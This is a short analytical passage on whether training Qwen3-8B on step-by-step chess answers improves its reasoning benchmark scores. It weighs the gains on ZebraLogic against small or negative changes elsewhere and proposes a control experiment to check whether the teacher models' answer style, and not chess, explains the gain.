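Full chess training raised the ZebraLogic score by 22 points and changed the other scores by less than two. The team also reports gains on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, but the AIME gain is less than one problem out of 30, and the fully trained chess model did not improve on LiveCodeBench. Some versions with mixed training did score higher on LiveCodeBench, and the best reached 30.5 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and chess, compared with 28.2 per cent without chess. These scores are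 consistent with a test of 131 problems, in which case the difference would be about three problems.

The last two columns are the most useful comparison because both versions were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, but only one was first trained to imitate chess answers. That version scored 14 points higher on ZebraLogic but slightly lower on four of the other five tests. Chess training thus seems to have prepared the model for one kind of reasoning but made it slightly worse on most of the other tests.

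It isn't clear that the chess itself was responsible. The imitation stage used answers in which stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, work through a problem step by step and reject options that break a rule. Qwen3-8B could have picked up this habit, which would be particularly helpful in a logic puzzle, from their answers on any subject. The model that gained 22 points on ZebraLogic also still couldn't play a proper game without a list of legal moves, so the gain did not come from playing chess well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same number of answers from the same teachers about a different subject and see whether its ZebraLogic score rises as much.
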